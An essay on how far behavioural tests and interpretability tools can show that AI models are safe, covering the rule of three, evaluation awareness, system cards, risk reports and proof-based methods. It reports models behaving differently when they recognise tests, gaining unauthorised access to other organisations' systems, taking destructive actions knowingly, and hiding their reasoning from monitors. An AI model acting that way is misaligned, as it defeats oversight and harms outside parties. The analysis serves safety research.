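When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If n independent trials produce no failures, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 checks without a failure, that limit is 1 per cent. A model that failed 1 per cent of the time would pass all 300 checks only about 1 time in 20.

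An upper limit of 1 per cent on the failure rate still allows 10,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take 3 million checks without a failure. Rare but catastrophic failures may never appear in a test of practical size, which is one reason to look inside a model.

The 1 per cent limit on the failure rate holds only if the checks are independent, resemble real use and would reveal any failure. Three hundred rewordings of one question may provide little more evidence than a single question. If the checks reveal only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 2 per cent.

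The bracket networks show what can happen when the inputs in use differ from those in the tests. If their developer had wanted the nesting rule, the 66 networks that always followed the counting rule would have passed nearly every ordinary test and then failed on every unfamiliar input. More tests of the same kind would have lowered the calculated limit without making it more relevant to unfamiliar inputs.

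A model that can recognise a test creates a similar problem, because it may behave differently when it thinks nobody is testing it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by a blogger called cheema, describes how Anthropic measured this in Claude Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated tests, and a second model judged whether awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. The second model judged that it had in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models.

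Suppose a model passes all 300 tests it is given, but passes 129 of them (43 per cent) only because it recognises them as tests. Those 129 provide no evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. The other 171 put an upper limit of about 1.8 per cent on how often it misbehaves, but only if they resemble real use. A model that misbehaved only when it was sure nobody was testing it could pass any number of tests, so its results would provide no such limit.

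Awareness of being tested might also make behaviour worse, if a model takes risks because it believes the consequences aren't real. cheema complains that Anthropic's system card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction. Without an estimate, outsiders can't correct the test results for the effect.

### How many planted faults a tool would have to find

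The rule of three can also show how much testing an interpretability tool needs. To be 95 per cent confident that a tool misses fewer than 5 per cent of harmful models, researchers would have to test it blind on about 60 independent cases, and it would have to find the fault in every one. Nanda tentatively defines high reliability as a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. Showing this by the same method would take about 3,000 cases. Sheshadri's study had 56 models with only 14 different behaviours, and its auditors missed many of them.

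Investigators can easily overlook something even when they know what they are looking for, as a search of Anthropic's records shows. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during tests. The company found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in a set of transcripts it had overlooked, in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic discovered this set only while preparing material for the evaluation organisation METR.

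Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The scan found the four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding known cases again is a sensible check, but there were only four. For four cases, the exact version of the rule puts the upper limit on the miss rate at 53 per cent, so a search that misses half of all incidents could still find them all. The four were also not independent, because they occurred in tests built by the same outside company. Searching so many transcripts reduces the risk of looking in the wrong place, but doesn't show how often the search misses an incident in a transcript it examines.

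### Internal evidence in system cards and risk reports

Developers have begun to include evidence from models' internals in their safety documents. A *system card* describes a new model's abilities and the results of its safety tests. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which make a broader argument about whether its models could cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic has used a tool in its audits that turns a model's activations into ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one copy of a model to put an activation into words and another to reconstruct the activation from those words. The training rewarded accurate reconstruction but did not directly reward true or readable descriptions.

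They used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and it indicated that the model sometimes believed it was in a test without saying so. They then supported the finding with independent methods, which was important because a description can help to reconstruct an activation without being true. The audit is a good example of internal evidence revealing something that the model's words did not, but it showed that something was present, which is easier than showing that something is absent.

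Anthropic also reports in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This finding helps explain behaviour that researchers had already seen. Predicting which new situations would lead to such actions would be a harder test.

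Anthropic's overall arguments rely less on internal evidence. In an earlier risk report, Anthropic calls its interpretability investigations "exploratory" and lists them among at least six kinds of evidence for one claim, that the model could not undermine the tests of its own alignment.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rests its argument about misalignment on eight claims. One is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", where pervasive misalignment is the kind that isn't confined to particular contexts. The report supports this claim in four ways:

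- Experience with earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Experience with training designed to produce bad behaviour suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The training of these particular models is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- The alignment assessment makes its presence unlikely.

The alignment assessment in Anthropic's system cards includes interpretability as well as behavioural tests, so internal evidence is only part of one of the four supports.

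The four supports are much stronger together if they are independent. Suppose someone starts with even odds, and "unlikely" evidence alone lowers the probability to 20 per cent, while "somewhat unlikely" evidence alone lowers it to 35 per cent. If all four supports are independent, they lower it to about 2 per cent. If they all depend on the same assumption, such as that earlier models had no undetected faults either, the probability may stay close to 20 per cent. These numbers are invented to illustrate why readers need to know how the supports are related as well as how strong each one is.

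Anthropic lists several limitations of its argument, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. METR reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which describes itself as relatively lightweight and based entirely on the report. The reviewers could judge whether the conclusions followed from the evidence Anthropic presented, but they could not examine the models.

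### A risk rating that rose

Anthropic's risk ratings are a vague kind of prediction. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. By September 2026, when it released Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised its rating from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

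The four known incidents are consistent with Anthropic's 2025 rating of a "very low" risk of catastrophe. None was a catastrophe, and the earliest with a known date, in January 2026, involved a version of Opus 4.6, which did not exist when Anthropic made its assessment. But almost any outcome short of a catastrophe would be consistent with that rating, so it was never likely to be refuted. A prediction of how often models would gain unauthorised access during tests would have been easier to check.

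The evidence that changed the rating was mainly behavioural, since Anthropic found the incidents by searching transcripts. Interpretability was then useful for investigating their causes. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and that Anthropic's interpretability team has put considerable work into them.

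### Amodei's bet and Nanda's doubts

Amodei begins his case for interpretability with the weakness of behavioural tests. A deceptive model would try to appear honest, so its answers might be informative but developers shouldn't rely on them. He hopes researchers will eventually have a "brain scan" for models that is highly likely to reveal many kinds of problem, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses in a model's safeguards. Developers would use these scans alongside other methods, much as a doctor scans a patient before and after treatment.

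In 2025, Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within 5 to 10 years. Anthropic also set a goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, but the success rates in auditing games suggest that it is still some way from doing so. It is too early to judge Amodei's longer-term prediction, and even when he made it, he worried that AI might become very powerful before interpretability had advanced that far.

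Nanda no longer believes that interpretability is the only realistic way to make safeguards for powerful AI highly reliable. Nanda thinks that people who reject behavioural tests because of their flaws often overlook equally serious flaws in interpretability. Interpretability tools miss things, and researchers have no independent record of what a network is really doing with which to measure progress. Models also seem to contain a long tail of untidy rules and special cases, and a capable enough model might learn to make its computations hard for the tools to read.

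Nanda doubts that any current approach, internal or behavioural, will give highly reliable safeguards against an AI far more intelligent than people. Nanda makes an exception for interpretability work done by large numbers of AI systems, because Nanda does not feel able to predict what it could achieve.

Amodei and Nanda both argue in their essays for more research on interpretability, and both would combine it with other methods. They disagree about how reliable it can become. The results so far support Nanda's view of today's tools, but they can't show what tools will be able to do in the 2030s.

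Both of their organisations have since changed direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that their team had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving practical safety problems. A year later, Lindsey reported a similar shift at Anthropic, whose interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks' mechanisms completely. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including ways to detect misaligned behaviour that doesn't show in a model's written reasoning.

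### Proofs and estimates in place of sampling

Some researchers are trying to avoid the limits of sampling by proving properties of networks. A proof covers every input in a specified set, including rare ones, and it holds whether or not the network can recognise a test.

In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proved minimum accuracies for 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. With four numbers, each chosen from 64 possibilities, there are about 17 million inputs, few enough for a computer to check them all. They wanted shorter proofs, which use an explanation of the network's mechanism to avoid checking each input. They divided the network's calculations into a part that the explanation covers and a remainder that looks like noise. The proof has to allow for the worst effect the remainder could have.

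"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" found that more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees, which makes proof a useful test of an explanation. But a proof must allow for the worst case at each step, and these allowances add up, so the guarantee can become too weak to be useful even if the real errors mostly cancel out. The transformers in the paper had a single layer, and Wilson Wu and colleagues' guarantees for networks trained on group operations also concerned very small networks.

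The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, is developing a less strict alternative. Its researchers try to estimate a network's behaviour from its structure, assuming that the unexplained parts are unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise. The estimate is not a guarantee, and later evidence can change it.

In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested this idea on rare outputs. They tried to estimate the probability that a language model with one, two or four layers would produce a particular token, when the true probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use about as much computation as 65,536 runs of the model. If the token never appeared in that many ordinary samples, one could only conclude, by the rule of three, that its probability was below about one in 22,000.

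The best methods searched for inputs that made the token more likely, then corrected for the bias this introduced. Methods that extrapolated from the model's activations also beat ordinary sampling, but so far they have done worse than the targeted searches.

In early 2026, the Center published a collection of even smaller networks, each with fewer than 1,500 weights, as a challenge to researchers because it could not yet fully explain some of them. GPT-3 has more than 100 million times as many weights. Another obstacle is defining what to prove. Gross and colleagues could define the right answer mathematically, but nobody has a definition of deception that would allow a similar proof about a chatbot.

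### Whether it is enough to improve on behavioural tests

A supporter of interpretability can reasonably reply that this standard is too high. Developers already release models based on behavioural tests that can't prove safety either, so an internal check only has to catch some faults that those tests miss.

How much an internal tool adds to behavioural tests depends on which harmful models it catches. Suppose that behavioural tests miss 20 per cent of harmful models and the internal tool misses 70 per cent. If the misses are independent, only 14 per cent of harmful models get past both. If the internal tool catches only models that the behavioural tests also catch, 20 per cent still get through. A weak tool that catches some of the models the tests miss can therefore be more useful than a strong one that duplicates the tests.

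Nanda makes this case for interpretability as one of several layers of defence. Simple probes use little enough compute to run continuously, and they can pass suspicious cases to a more compute-intensive check. Internal tools might also improve behavioural tests. If researchers could alter a model's activations so that it no longer represented its situation as a test, its behaviour would be better evidence of what it would do in real use. This would address one of the main reasons the rule of three fails.

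The evidence that internal tools add much is still mixed. They gave little or no advantage in several auditing games, and the best of them gave only a small one in Zhong's experiments. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI agents using their newer tool were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents without it, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. Such successes are more likely to be published than failures.

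Tools that examine a model's internals may become more valuable as behavioural methods weaken. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. One reader of Nanda's essay pointed out that developers work hard to make a commercial model sound friendly, while researchers put much less effort into what their deliberately flawed models say. Published comparisons might therefore make asking a model about its aims look more reliable than it would be in practice.

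The layered approach supports a weaker conclusion than the four-step argument. It can justify the claim that a developer is likely to catch more harmful models than before, but not that a particular model is safe because an inspection found nothing. A developer that treated the extra layer as proof of safety might test less thoroughly or give the model more freedom, and lose the benefit.

Lee and colleagues propose studying a model's internals to predict which inputs will make it fail, then testing those inputs. This use of interpretability doesn't depend on proving absence. For instance, if the model represents gender and profession in overlapping ways, researchers would expect translation errors when the usual association between the two breaks down, even if nobody had noticed such errors yet. Finding that "@@" disrupted Claude's line breaks was a small success of this kind.

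Lee and colleagues also rated four common families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and none met all three standards. They rated sparse autoencoders "maybe" for falsifiability and prediction but failed them on reproducibility, partly because the features depend on the data used to find them. In one case they cite, researchers studying chat conversations found a feature linked to refusing harmful requests, but it did not carry over when the same model read ordinary web text.
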